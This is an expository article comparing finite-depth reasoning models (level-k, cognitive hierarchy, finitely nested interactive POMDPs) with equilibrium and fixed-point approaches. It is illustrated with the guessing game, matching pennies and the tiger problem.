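# Finite-depth models of other agents' reasoning, compared with fixed-point models

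## The regress of mutual prediction and the ways of ending it

Suppose Ann's best choice depends on what Bob will choose, and Bob's depends on what Ann will choose. Ann's forecast of Bob then has to include Bob's forecast of Ann, which includes Ann's forecast of Bob, and so on with no natural end. This is the regress of mutual prediction. A simple example is a guessing game in which many players each name a number from 0 to 100, simultaneously and without talking. The player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, and players who tie split it.

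Someone who gives the other players no thought might name anything. Numbers picked at random average about 50, and 50 is also the number that catches the eye, so it makes a reasonable starting point. A player who expects an average of 50 should name two thirds of it, 33.3. But if one player can work this out, so can the rest, and in a room full of people naming 33.3 the number to name is 22.2. Another step gives 14.8, and the one after that 9.9. The economist Rosemarie Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, wrote the rule for any multiplier p: a player who takes n steps of reasoning names 50·pⁿ. (The rule ignores the small effect of a player's own number on the average. In a group of fifteen whose other members average 50, the exact target is 32.6 and not 33.3, and Nagel saw no sign that her players bothered with the correction.)

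None of these numbers is an equilibrium. If everyone named 14.8, any one player would do better by going lower, and the same holds for every positive number. To prove this, Nagel supposes that there is an equilibrium in which players sometimes name positive numbers. Let k be the highest number that anyone names with positive probability. Two thirds of the average is then below k, so a player who names k would have a better chance of winning with a smaller number. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, because they then share the prize, and a player who alone switched to a higher number would lose their share.

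Players can also reason their way to 0 without starting from 50. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and a player never gains by naming more than that. A player who is sure that all the others see this can rule out everything above 44.4. A player who is also sure that the others are sure of it can rule out everything above 29.6. Each further cut requires one more layer of belief about beliefs, and it takes infinitely many cuts to rule out every guess except 0. After any finite number of cuts, a range of guesses remains, whereas reasoning from 50 gives a single number at every step only because it assumes a starting point.

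### Best responses and equilibrium

A *best response* is an action with the highest expected payoff given how the other players behave. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, give the usual formal definition for two players. Let ν(b) be the probability that a player assigns to the opponent's action b, and π(a, b) the player's payoff from a when the opponent plays b. Then a is a best response to ν if it maximises the sum of ν(b)·π(a, b) over all b.

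The game of matching pennies illustrates the definition. Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Each cell below lists the matcher's payoff first.

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Matcher shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

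If the matcher thinks the mismatcher will show heads with probability q, showing heads yields q on average and showing tails yields 1 − q, so the best response is heads when q is above one half and tails when it is below. A matcher who expects heads shows heads. A mismatcher who foresees this shows tails, a matcher who foresees that also shows tails, and a mismatcher who foresees that shows heads, which brings the matcher back to heads. The choices repeat every four steps, whereas in the guessing game further steps move the guesses toward a limit.

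Randomisation stops the circle. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over actions, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium has both players showing heads with probability one half. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever they do, so neither has a reason to change. If either player favoured one side, the opponent could exploit it. An equilibrium is thus a *fixed point*, because if every player predicts the others' equilibrium strategies, their own equilibrium strategy is still optimal. The guessing game's only equilibrium, in which everyone chooses 0, is also a fixed point.

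A game can have more than one fixed point, however. If the guessing game's multiplier is 1, the winner is whoever comes closest to the average, and with more than two players, everyone naming the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number. With a multiplier above 1 and enough players, everyone naming 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone naming 100. Even with a multiplier of two thirds, allowing only whole numbers adds a second equilibrium in which everyone names 1.

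### From Holmes and Moriarty to types

In 1935 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern used this puzzle to attack the assumption, then common in economics, that people in an equilibrium foresee the future perfectly. In his example, taken from Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes is fleeing by train from Professor Moriarty and can ride through to Dover or get out at a station on the way. Moriarty catches him only by choosing the same stop. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will go there too, so Holmes should get out early. But then Moriarty should also get out early, so Holmes should ride on. The game has the same structure as matching pennies. Morgenstern concluded that perfect foresight contradicts itself, since each man would have to foresee a choice that depends on the other's prediction of his own. Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium*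 (2017), a blog post on this argument, notes that the example later appeared in the game theory that Morgenstern developed with the mathematician John von Neumann. In that theory, mixed strategies remove the contradiction because each player can correctly foresee the other's probabilities without foreseeing the choice itself.

Morgenstern observes that people do calculate how their own behaviour and that of others will affect each other, but that the chain of supposed reactions "breaks off comparatively soon". Liu and Ziegler quote this passage at the start of their paper.

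A year later Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), described the regress in the stock market. He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. Each reader is trying to outguess the others, so picking the faces one finds prettiest is no way to win, and neither is picking those that average opinion really finds prettiest. Players reach what Keynes called the third degree when they try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and he believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees. He argued that it makes no sense to pay 25 for a share that one believes to be worth 30 if one also believes that the market will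 price it at 20 in three months. Nagel treats Keynes's contest as the guessing game with a multiplier of 1. That multiplier does not lower the guesses from one step of reasoning to the next, so a player who starts from 50 names 50 at every depth, and an experimenter could not tell from the guess how deeply the player had reasoned.

In all these cases the players know the rules and one another's aims. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, by the economist John Harsanyi (1967), takes up the harder case in which they do not. One example is price competition between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's payoffs, which Harsanyi called its first-order expectation. It also depends on what the first firm thinks the second believes about the first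 firm's payoffs (second order), on what it thinks the second firm takes the first firm's first-order expectation to be (third order), and so on without end. Formally, an expectation of order k is a probability distribution over the other player's possible expectations of order k − 1. The number of expectations grows quickly with the number of players, so in a five-player game each player has 4 first-order and 16 second-order expectations to form. Harsanyi thought this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

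Harsanyi replaced the chain with a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a *type* for each player. A type describes all of a player's private information, which for each firm covers its costs, its finances, and how much it has found out about its rival. All players know the probabilities, but each sees only their own type. The firms still don't know each other's costs, but they now know every rule of the game, including the odds, so the existing methods of game theory apply. Harsanyi also described the same model as one in which each player is drawn at random from a large population of possible players, mixed in proportions that everyone knows.

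Explaining how a type can contain an infinite chain of beliefs requires two terms from probability. A *prior* is the probability distribution an agent holds over the possibilities before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior* is the distribution it holds afterwards. Bayes's rule gives the posterior by multiplying each possibility's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that possibility, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

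Suppose that each firm's costs are either low or high. The lottery makes both low with probability 0.4 and both high with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A firm with low costs therefore assigns probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to its rival having low costs too. A low-cost rival would assign probability 0.8 to the firm having low costs, and a high-cost rival only 0.2, so the firm expects the rival's probability to be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. One order higher, the firm considers what the rival expects the firm to believe about the rival's costs, and the same calculation gives 0.608. These orders of belief continue without end, but the firm's own type and the lottery's four probabilities determine all of them.

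The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Bayesian Games* state that every type in a model of this kind generates an infinite hierarchy of beliefs whose levels agree with one another by construction. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that, under mild mathematical conditions, Harsanyi's device can also express every consistent infinite hierarchy. They constructed the space of all such hierarchies and proved that each one can itself serve as a type.

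Types solve only part of the problem, though, because they specify what each player believes about the others' payoffs and information but not what anyone will do. Harsanyi acknowledged that his construction was a partial answer, since the new game still needed a solution. He solved it with Nash equilibrium, in which every type of every player responds optimally to the others' strategies. The framework therefore uses types to end the regress about knowledge and a fixed point to end the regress about action. It also treats players as able to follow the chain of beliefs to any depth. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, later generalised it to include players who cannot.

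### Three answers

The simplest way to end the regress is *truncation*, which means cutting it off at some depth, as Morgenstern thought people do. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of methods by which computer programs predict one another, describes the typical procedure. Agent A predicts agent B by simulating B's decision, which requires simulating B's prediction of A, and so on to a depth chosen in advance. At the bottom, the procedure assumes some behaviour instead of simulating it, for instance that all actions are equally likely. This assumption is the level-0 model. The best response to it becomes the prediction one level up, and this step repeats at each level until it gives A's actual choice. The sequence 50, 33.3, 22.2 is calculated this way.

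Truncating the regress requires assuming a depth and a level-0 behaviour, on which all the higher levels depend. As Albrecht and Stone point out, it also requires assuming that each agent believes it reasons more deeply than the other, and treats the other as choosing optimally given the other's beliefs. Liu and Ziegler distinguish two explanations for a player's depth. A player who names 22.2 may be unable to think a step further, or may be able to but believe that the other players will stop at 33.3. The second kind of player would name a lower number on learning that the others were cleverer than expected. Level-k models, the best known of this family, usually don't specify which explanation applies.

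Equilibrium theory instead uses predictions that remain correct when everyone acts on them. It needs no level-0 model, and no agent has to reason a step further than the others. But it must assume that each agent's beliefs about the others' strategies are correct and, where there are several fixed points, that all the agents have arrived at the same one. Common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all players are rational, are certain that the others are, and so on without end, does not guarantee this. It implies only that each player chooses a *rationalizable* action, one that such reasoning cannot rule out. In the guessing game, according to Nagel, common knowledge of rationality leaves only 0. In matching pennies it rules out nothing, because heads and tails are each a best response to something a rational opponent might do. Correct beliefs therefore need another source, such as long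 experience with the same opponents. Reflective oracles, a construction from theoretical computer science, provide them by stipulation. Programs consult a randomising device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

A player can also predict an opponent's behaviour without modelling the reasoning behind it. The classic method is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player assumes that the opponent's actions follow a fixed probability distribution, estimates that distribution from the frequencies of past moves, and plays a best response to the estimate. A matcher who has seen heads in seven rounds out of ten puts the probability of heads at 0.7 and shows heads. The estimate is the same whether the opponent was reasoning three levels deep or tossing a weighted coin. More elaborate versions let the estimated probabilities depend on recent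 events, or fit a decision tree or a neural network to the record of play.

Forecasting from past behaviour requires no level-0 model or equilibrium, but it does require a record that helps predict what comes next. Albrecht and Stone say the difficulty is deciding which parts of the history to use. A forecaster who conditions on too little misses what the opponent is responding to, while conditioning on too much may require more rounds than the game will last. In the first round of the guessing game, strangers have no record of each other's play, so a player who wants to forecast the average from past behaviour has to use data from some other game.

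## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

People who have played many similar games can reach an equilibrium by trial and error, without understanding why it is one. People new to a game must reason their way to it, either by solving for a fixed point or by repeatedly ruling out actions, sometimes without end. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, surveyed experiments on people's first plays of unfamiliar games and concluded that people tend to avoid both kinds of reasoning. Most players instead start with a naive guess about what the others will do and adjust it a few times.

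Economists who build finite-depth models hold that a model of thinking should describe the steps people take. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, cite Reinhard Selten, who wrote that the natural way of looking at a game is "not based on circular concepts, but rather on a step-by-step reasoning procedure". Proponents apply this argument to the choices people make when they first play a game, and accept that experience often leads players to equilibrium. But when a game has several equilibria, those first choices may determine which one the players learn.

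A model can also avoid fixed points by assuming that players are rational and have only a few layers of belief about each other's rationality. But such a model allows a wide range of guesses in the guessing game and rules out no choice in matching pennies, and Crawford and colleagues object that predictions this loose are often useless. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models make sharper predictions by adding an assumption about level-0 behaviour.

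### The level-k rule

The level-k model grew out of Nagel's work on guessing games and two papers by the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, the earlier of which is *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994). The modeller first specifies how a level-0 player behaves. A level-1 player believes that all the others are level 0 and chooses a best response. A level-2 player believes that all the others are level 1, and in general a level-k player chooses a best response to level k − 1. In the guessing game, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 therefore choose 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8.

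Players differ in level, so predicting a group's behaviour also requires the share of players at each level, which modellers usually estimate from data. They tend to find few or no level-0 players. Crawford and colleagues therefore treat level 0 as existing mainly in other players' minds. A level-1 player assumes the others are level 0, and a level-2 player assumes that level-1 players assume this, so the model can work even if no actual player is level 0.

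### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-3 player in this model is certain that everyone else is level 2, and makes no allowance for anyone who thinks less. Camerer and colleagues replaced that belief with a mixture. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a level-k player knows the relative proportions of all the lower levels but believes that nobody else has reached level k. The true share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

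f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps in the population. A player at each level has to do all the calculations of the levels below and combine the results, so if working memory is limited, fewer and fewer people should take each further step. The Poisson distribution has this property because f(k)/f(k − 1) = τ/k. With τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player, 0.75 level-2 players for every level-1 player, and 0.5 level-3 players for every level-2 player. In four of the five data sets that Camerer and colleagues examined, letting the share of each level up to 7 vary freely improved the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by less than 1 percent. They suggest a τ of 1.5 for predicting behaviour in new games.

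A level-k player's beliefs are the shares of the levels below k, rescaled to add up to 1. The weight on a lower level h is f(h) divided by the sum f(0) + … + f(k − 1).

With τ = 1.5, the first three shares are f(0) = 0.223, f(1) = 0.335 and f(2) = 0.251. A level-1 player in the guessing game considers only level 0 and guesses 33.3, as before. A level-2 player puts weight 0.223/(0.223 + 0.335) = 0.4 on level 0 and 0.6 on level 1. This player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, or 26.7. A level-3 player puts weights of 0.276, 0.414 and 0.310 on levels 0, 1 and 2, expects an average of 0.276 × 50 + 0.414 × 33.3 + 0.310 × 26.7 = 35.9, and guesses 23.9.

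| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The guesses fall more slowly in the hierarchy because every player still allows for those at lower levels, which also makes deeper players better forecasters. If the shares in the table are right, the hierarchy predicts a group average of 33.5. The level-3 player's forecast of 35.9 is 2.4 too high, and the level-4 player's is 0.8 too high. With the same shares, the level-k rule gives an average of 30.3. The level-3 player then expects 22.2, which is 8 too low, and the level-4 player expects 14.8, which is more than 15 too low. Camerer and colleagues count this in their model's favour, since it seems odd that thinking harder should make a player's beliefs worse.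 Crawford and colleagues think it matters little, because players above level 3 are rare.

The two models differ more in games where the best response is to do the opposite of everyone else. Suppose many firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market with room for a fraction d of them. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 otherwise, while firms that stay out earn 0.5. Level-0 firms enter half the time. If d is 0.3, a level-1 firm expects the market to be overcrowded and stays out. Under the level-k rule, a level-2 firm expects no other firm to enter, so it enters. A level-3 firm expects all the others to enter, so it stays out, and higher levels continue to alternate. The pattern is the same for every d below one half, so the model predicts as much entry when d is 0.1 as when it is 0.4, and a jump in entry at one half.

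In experiments, entry rises steadily with demand and comes so close to the equilibrium number that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman compared it to magic. The cognitive hierarchy model comes closer to this pattern. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 firm expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of the others to enter a small market, so it enters when d is 0.3 and stays out when d is 0.1. The fit is imperfect because, for any τ above about 1.25, the model predicts slightly more entry just below d = 0.5 than just above it.

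Both models also give a definite prediction in many games with several equilibria. In one of the games that Camerer and colleagues analyse, each player chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose the safe action always has a payoff of 0.4, and the risky one has a payoff of 1 if everyone takes it and 0 otherwise. Everyone playing safe and everyone taking the risk are both equilibria. A level-1 player with one partner expects the partner to choose each action with probability 0.5, so the risky action has an expected payoff of 0.5 and the player takes it. With two partners, the chance that both take the risk is 0.25, so the player chooses the safe action. Higher levels make the same choice as level 1 in each case. The models therefore predict that larger groups will reach the safe equilibrium, which has the lower payoff, more often, as they do in experiments.

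Camerer and colleagues assume that players at level k ignore others at their own level. They justify this partly by noting that people tend to be overconfident about their relative skill. They also point out that players who allowed for others at their own level would have to hold correct beliefs about those players' choices, so the model would need a fixed point at every level. They tested this version on five data sets, and it fitted worse than the original.

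### Noisy choice and the logit response

In the models so far, every player above level 0 chooses the best response without error. Real players make mistakes, and even one can make a model unusable for maximum likelihood, the usual method of statistical estimation. This method multiplies the probabilities that a model assigns to the observed choices, so if one choice has a probability of zero, the whole product is zero, however well the model predicts the rest.

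The *logit response* avoids this problem by giving every action some probability and better actions more. If u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the player chooses a with probability

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The precision parameter λ controls the noise. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches an exact best response. Suppose that the matcher in matching pennies expects heads with probability 0.7, so that heads pays 0.7 on average and tails pays 0.3. With λ = 5, the matcher shows heads 88 percent of the time. If the matcher expects heads with probability 0.9, the wrong choice costs more, and the figure rises to 98 percent. The logit response therefore predicts which mistakes will be common as well as allowing for mistakes in general.

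Modellers who apply level-k often let players at levels 1 and above make logit errors, but have each level respond as if the level below made none. The standard cognitive hierarchy model doesn't need these errors, because its level-0 players choose at random and so give every action some probability. Adding noise at the higher levels requires another parameter, and Camerer and colleagues found that it generally improved the fit only a little.

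Equilibrium models can also include noise. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, each player's choice probabilities are a noisy response, usually logit, to the others' actual choice probabilities. This keeps the assumption of correct beliefs but drops exact best responses, whereas the cognitive hierarchy does the reverse. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) describes a more general model in which players choose noisily and also underestimate how responsive the others are to payoffs. The cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this model. The paper's experiments found significant evidence of noise that depends on payoffs and, in some games, of players underestimating the others' responsiveness.

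### Choosing level-0

Most applications have level-0 players choose uniformly at random, which Camerer and colleagues call a placeholder assumption. In the guessing game, level 0 could instead name the number that stands out without changing the predictions, since the average guess is 50 either way. In other games the two assumptions lead to different predictions. In the hide-and-seek experiments of Ariel Rubinstein and Amos Tversky, one player hid a prize in one of several labelled places and another searched for it. The labels did not affect the payoffs, but players in both roles responded to them in ways that the game's only equilibrium cannot explain. Crawford and Iriberri later accounted for the pattern by assuming that level 0 favours the places that stand out.

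Games with messages need a third kind of level 0. In a game of pure conflict, equilibrium theory predicts that players will ignore messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, but people send false ones and sometimes fool each other. In Crawford's model, level-0 senders tell the truth and level-0 receivers believe them. A level-1 sender lies because it expects the receiver to believe the lie.

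Critics call level 0 a free parameter, since a modeller who can choose it afresh for every game can fit a wide range of behaviour. The choice of level 0 also affects how many steps of reasoning a player seems to have taken. If the guessing game's multiplier is one half, a player who starts from 50 names 25 after one step, while a player who starts from 100 needs two steps to name the same number. Nagel therefore also used a multiplier of two thirds, for which the two starting points give different sequences, and the first-round guesses clustered around the steps from 50. Camerer and colleagues found a related problem in some of Stahl and Wilson's data. In three of the games, many people chose the equilibrium action although no number of steps from a random level 0 leads to it. They note that the model would fit if some level-0 players chose the equilibrium action, but a change of that kind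 could correct almost any failure of the model.

The modellers reply that they choose level 0 by a single principle. In all three versions, level 0 is a naive first impression of how others will behave, formed before considering their incentives, and it follows the same rule for hiders and seekers. This principle restricts the modeller, but it leaves open what counts as naive in a new game, and the salience-based level 0 for hide-and-seek was proposed after the data it explains. Crawford and colleagues themselves call for more work on overfitting and on whether estimates from one kind of game apply to another.

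Liu and Ziegler work out which predictions remain if level 0 can be anything. In most games, a cognitive hierarchy with an arbitrary level 0 and arbitrary shares of players at each level can produce any action that is a best response to some belief, so it rules out no more than rationality alone. Level-k rules out more. In the guessing game, a level-2 player can't guess above 44.4, or a level-3 player above 29.6, whatever level 0 does. A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy could still guess almost 66.7 by believing that nearly everyone is at level 0 and guesses 100. The critics are therefore largely right about the cognitive hierarchy if nothing outside the data fixes level 0, but their criticism applies less to level-k, provided that something outside the data fixes the player's level.

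### What a level measures

A player's level may reflect a limit on reasoning or a belief that others think less, and the founding papers contain elements of both explanations. In *On Players' Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1995), types differ in how they model the other players and in how well they can find the best choice given that model. Camerer and colleagues appeal to both working memory and overconfidence. Crawford and colleagues think people stop mainly because they expect others to go no further, but consider the evidence inconclusive.

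Liu and Ziegler use a separate number for each of the two readings. The first number, k, is the player's type, a private label that determines the player's payoffs and limits what the player may believe about the opponent. A type-0 player earns the same payoff whatever happens, so any level-0 behaviour is rational for that player. Players of type 1 and above have the payoffs of the original game, and in the level-k version a type-k player is certain that the opponent is of type k − 1. The second number, n, counts the rounds of reasoning about rationality and these beliefs that the player completes. A low n represents a mental limit, while a low k represents a belief that others are shallow reasoners, which a player can hold even with unlimited n.

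Their main result for level-k is that a type-k player who completes at least k rounds makes exactly the level-k choice. If the player stops earlier, the theory predicts only that the action survives n rounds of eliminating dominated actions (those worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does). They illustrate this with the following game, in which the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
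|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Suppose the level-0 row player chooses Down and the level-0 column player chooses Right. At level 1, the row player's best response to Right is Down, and the column player's best response to Down is Centre. At level 2, the row player expects Centre and plays Middle, while the column player expects Down and plays Centre again. A type-3 row player who can follow all of this expects Centre and plays Middle. If the same player completes only one round, all three rows remain possible. After two rounds, the player knows that a rational opponent never chooses Right, which rules out Down but leaves Up and Middle.

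A limit on reasoning therefore only produces the single guesses for which level-k models are known if the player also has a definite belief about the opponent. Given that belief, a type-k player with unlimited reasoning ability acts just like someone who can manage only k rounds, because neither would gain from thinking beyond what the opponent will do. Liu and Ziegler therefore suggest that experimenters can interpret the levels they estimate as beliefs about others instead of as evidence of mental limits.

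In the cognitive hierarchy model, Liu and Ziegler likewise recover the standard level-k choice when a player completes at least k rounds of reasoning, but even with unlimited reasoning, that choice may be inconsistent with believing that the opponent is rational. If more than two thirds of the population is at level 0 and plays Right, row players at every level above 0 choose Down, even though two rounds of elimination rule it out, because they still believe that their opponent is probably at level 0, however far they can reason.

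## Interactive POMDPs: planning with nested beliefs

In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, all players act once, at the same time, without learning anything about each other during play. By contrast, two drivers approaching the same junction each act many times, see only part of the scene, and learn from each other's movements as they go. To predict the other's next move, each driver has to estimate what the other has seen and now believes, including what the other believes about the driver making the prediction.

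Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) proposed the *interactive POMDP* for such problems in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. An agent assigns a probability to every combination of a state of the world and a model of the other agent. It revises these probabilities after each observation and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Because the models can themselves contain models, the regress arises again, and the computable version of the framework stops it at a finite depth.

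### Planning by a single agent

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, describes one agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. It consists of sets of states, actions, and possible observations, along with three functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The observation function gives the probability of each observation, given the new state and the action that led to it. The reward function gives the payoff of each action in each state.

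The agent holds a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states, and updates it by Bayes's rule after every step. The belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for its next choice, so a policy can assign an action to each belief. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that this turns the problem into one without hidden states, since the agent always knows its own belief.

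The standard example is the tiger game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize's door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side otherwise. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, the expected reward is 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 for opening the right door and 10 − 110p for opening the left door. An agent with only one step left should therefore open the right door if p is above 0.9, open the left door if p is below 0.1, and otherwise listen.

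An agent with more steps left can use what it hears. If p starts at 0.5, a growl from the left raises it to 0.85, and a second growl from the left raises it to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. With three steps available, the agent can listen twice, then open the opposite door if both growls came from the same side and listen again if they didn't. This plan earns 2.72 on average, while listening three times earns −3.

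In a two-agent version of the problem, either agent can open a door, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever one is opened. An ordinary POMDP can represent the second agent only as noise in the transition function. For example, each door might open by itself with probability 0.1 at every turn. The growls the first agent hears then become less informative, because the tiger may have moved between one growl and the next. The noise also stays the same over time, so the first agent cannot learn from experience to better predict what the second will do.

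### Putting the other agent into the state

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the planning agent i and the other agent j. In i's interactive POMDP, each state pairs a physical state with a model of j. A model contains j's past observations, a rule that turns them into probabilities over j's actions, and a description of how j receives its observations.

The framework allows two kinds of model. A *subintentional* model predicts j's actions without attributing beliefs or aims to it. Examples are the no-information model, in which j takes every action with equal probability, and fictitious play. An *intentional* model treats j as a rational planner with beliefs and preferences. It corresponds to a type in Harsanyi's sense and consists of j's belief and what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the *frame*, which contains j's available actions, powers of observation, rewards and the other fixed features of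 its decision problem.

Two assumptions protect the agents' autonomy. The first is that i's actions cannot directly change j's model, which rules out what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call "mind control". To change j's beliefs, i has to change something in the world that j can observe. The second is that i cannot directly observe j's model, so it must infer j's beliefs and preferences from their effects. In the two-agent tiger game, for example, i cannot see which door j opens, but it may hear a creak.

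An interactive POMDP describes the problem from one agent's perspective. Each agent solves its own, and their aims may conflict. In a *decentralised POMDP*, by contrast, the agents share a reward, and a central planner works out a joint policy before they start. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), which surveys multi-agent formalisms, likewise assigns decentralised POMDPs to cooperation and interactive POMDPs to problems that require recursive inference about others' beliefs.

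If j also reasons about i, j's belief covers models of i, and those models may contain beliefs about j. In general this nesting has no end, and a computer can reach the optimal plan only in the limit. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define a *finitely nested* version. A level-0 belief concerns only the physical state, and a level-0 agent solves an ordinary POMDP in which the other agent is treated as noise. A level-1 belief covers the physical state and the other agent's level-0 models. A level-2 belief covers the physical state and models up to level 1, and so on.

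The levels in an interactive POMDP don't exactly match those in a level-k model. A level-0 agent in an interactive POMDP is a competent planner that ignores the other agent's reasoning and treats its actions as noise. If that noise makes all the actions equally likely, the agent behaves like a level-1 player in a level-k model. The interactive POMDP therefore still makes an assumption about non-strategic behaviour, but one level lower. In the original definition, an agent can also spread its belief over all lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's later work on solvers uses a narrower version, closer to the level-k rule, in which a level-l agent considers only models of level l − 1.

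The nesting comes from the Recursive Modeling Method, which Gmytrasiewicz had worked on with Edmund Durfee. Agents using that method also model each other's models, and the nesting can stop at the no-information model. The interactive POMDP adds belief updates and planning over a sequence of steps.

### Updating a belief about beliefs

After every action and observation, i must revise its belief about the world and about j together. Its calculation has four steps.

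1. It predicts j's action. For each model of j that it considers possible, i solves j's decision problem to find the best action. If several actions are equally good, i gives them equal probability.
2. It predicts the physical change that would follow from j's action combined with its own.
3. It predicts what j would have observed in the new state and how j would have updated its belief as a result.
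4. It weighs each resulting combination by the probability of its own observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Let a be i's action, c an action of j, o what i observed and w something j may have observed. The new belief in physical state s′ and model m′ is then

b′(s′, m′) = β Σ b(s, m) · P(c | m) · T(s, a, c, s′) · O_j(w | s′, a, c) · τ(m, c, w, m′) · O_i(o | s′, a, c),

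where the sum runs over all earlier states s and models m and over all c and w, and β does the rescaling. T is the transition function, and O_i and O_j are the two agents' observation functions. The factor τ is 1 if a j with model m that did c and observed w would now have model m′, and 0 otherwise. Since i's actions cannot alter j's frame, the two models can differ only in j's belief.

The third step makes the calculation recursive. To work out how j's beliefs have changed, i must simulate j's belief update, and if j is at level 1 or above, that update includes j's simulation of i's update. The recursion ends at level 0, where the agent updates its beliefs as in an ordinary POMDP. As in the single-agent case, the resulting belief summarises i's whole history, so i does not need to store its past observations.

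### The value of a belief

Planning uses the same structure as the single-agent problem. The value of a belief is the expected reward of the best action now plus the discounted value of the belief that i will hold afterwards:

U(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s, m) · P(c | m) · R(s, a, c) + γ Σ P(o | a, b) · U(b′) ]

The first sum runs over s, m and c, and the second over i's possible observations o. R is i's reward, b′ is the updated belief, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. *Value iteration* solves the equation by starting with any estimate of U, using it to evaluate the right-hand side, and repeating with the improved estimate this gives.

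Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that value iteration in the finitely nested version converges to a single value function from any starting estimate. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between -100 and 100, 66 rounds starting from an estimate of zero bring the error below 1. The number of rounds does not depend on the level of nesting, although the work in each round does. The limit is a fixed point, but of a different kind from a Nash equilibrium. Agent i's plan is consistent with its own later choices, but its predictions about agent j come from the lower levels and may be wrong.

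According to the second theorem, the value function is piecewise linear and convex for any finite number of steps. In the single-agent tiger game with one step left, for example, the expected payoffs of the three actions are straight lines in p: 110p − 100, 10 − 110p and −1. The agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff, so its value function is the highest of the three lines at each p. With more steps, each line represents a whole plan. A program can therefore store a set of lines (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) instead of calculating a separate value for each of infinitely many beliefs.

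### Two agents and one tiger

In the two-agent tiger game, each agent can listen or open either door, and its payoff depends only on its own action and the tiger's position. The other agent still matters because it can make the tiger move. Growls are 85 percent accurate, as before. Each agent also hears creaks if the other agent opened a door, or silence if it didn't, with 90 percent accuracy.

Suppose i is a level-1 agent who believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.5, and knows that j is a level-0 agent with the same belief. Both agents then act. Agent i listens, and hears a growl on the left and no creak.

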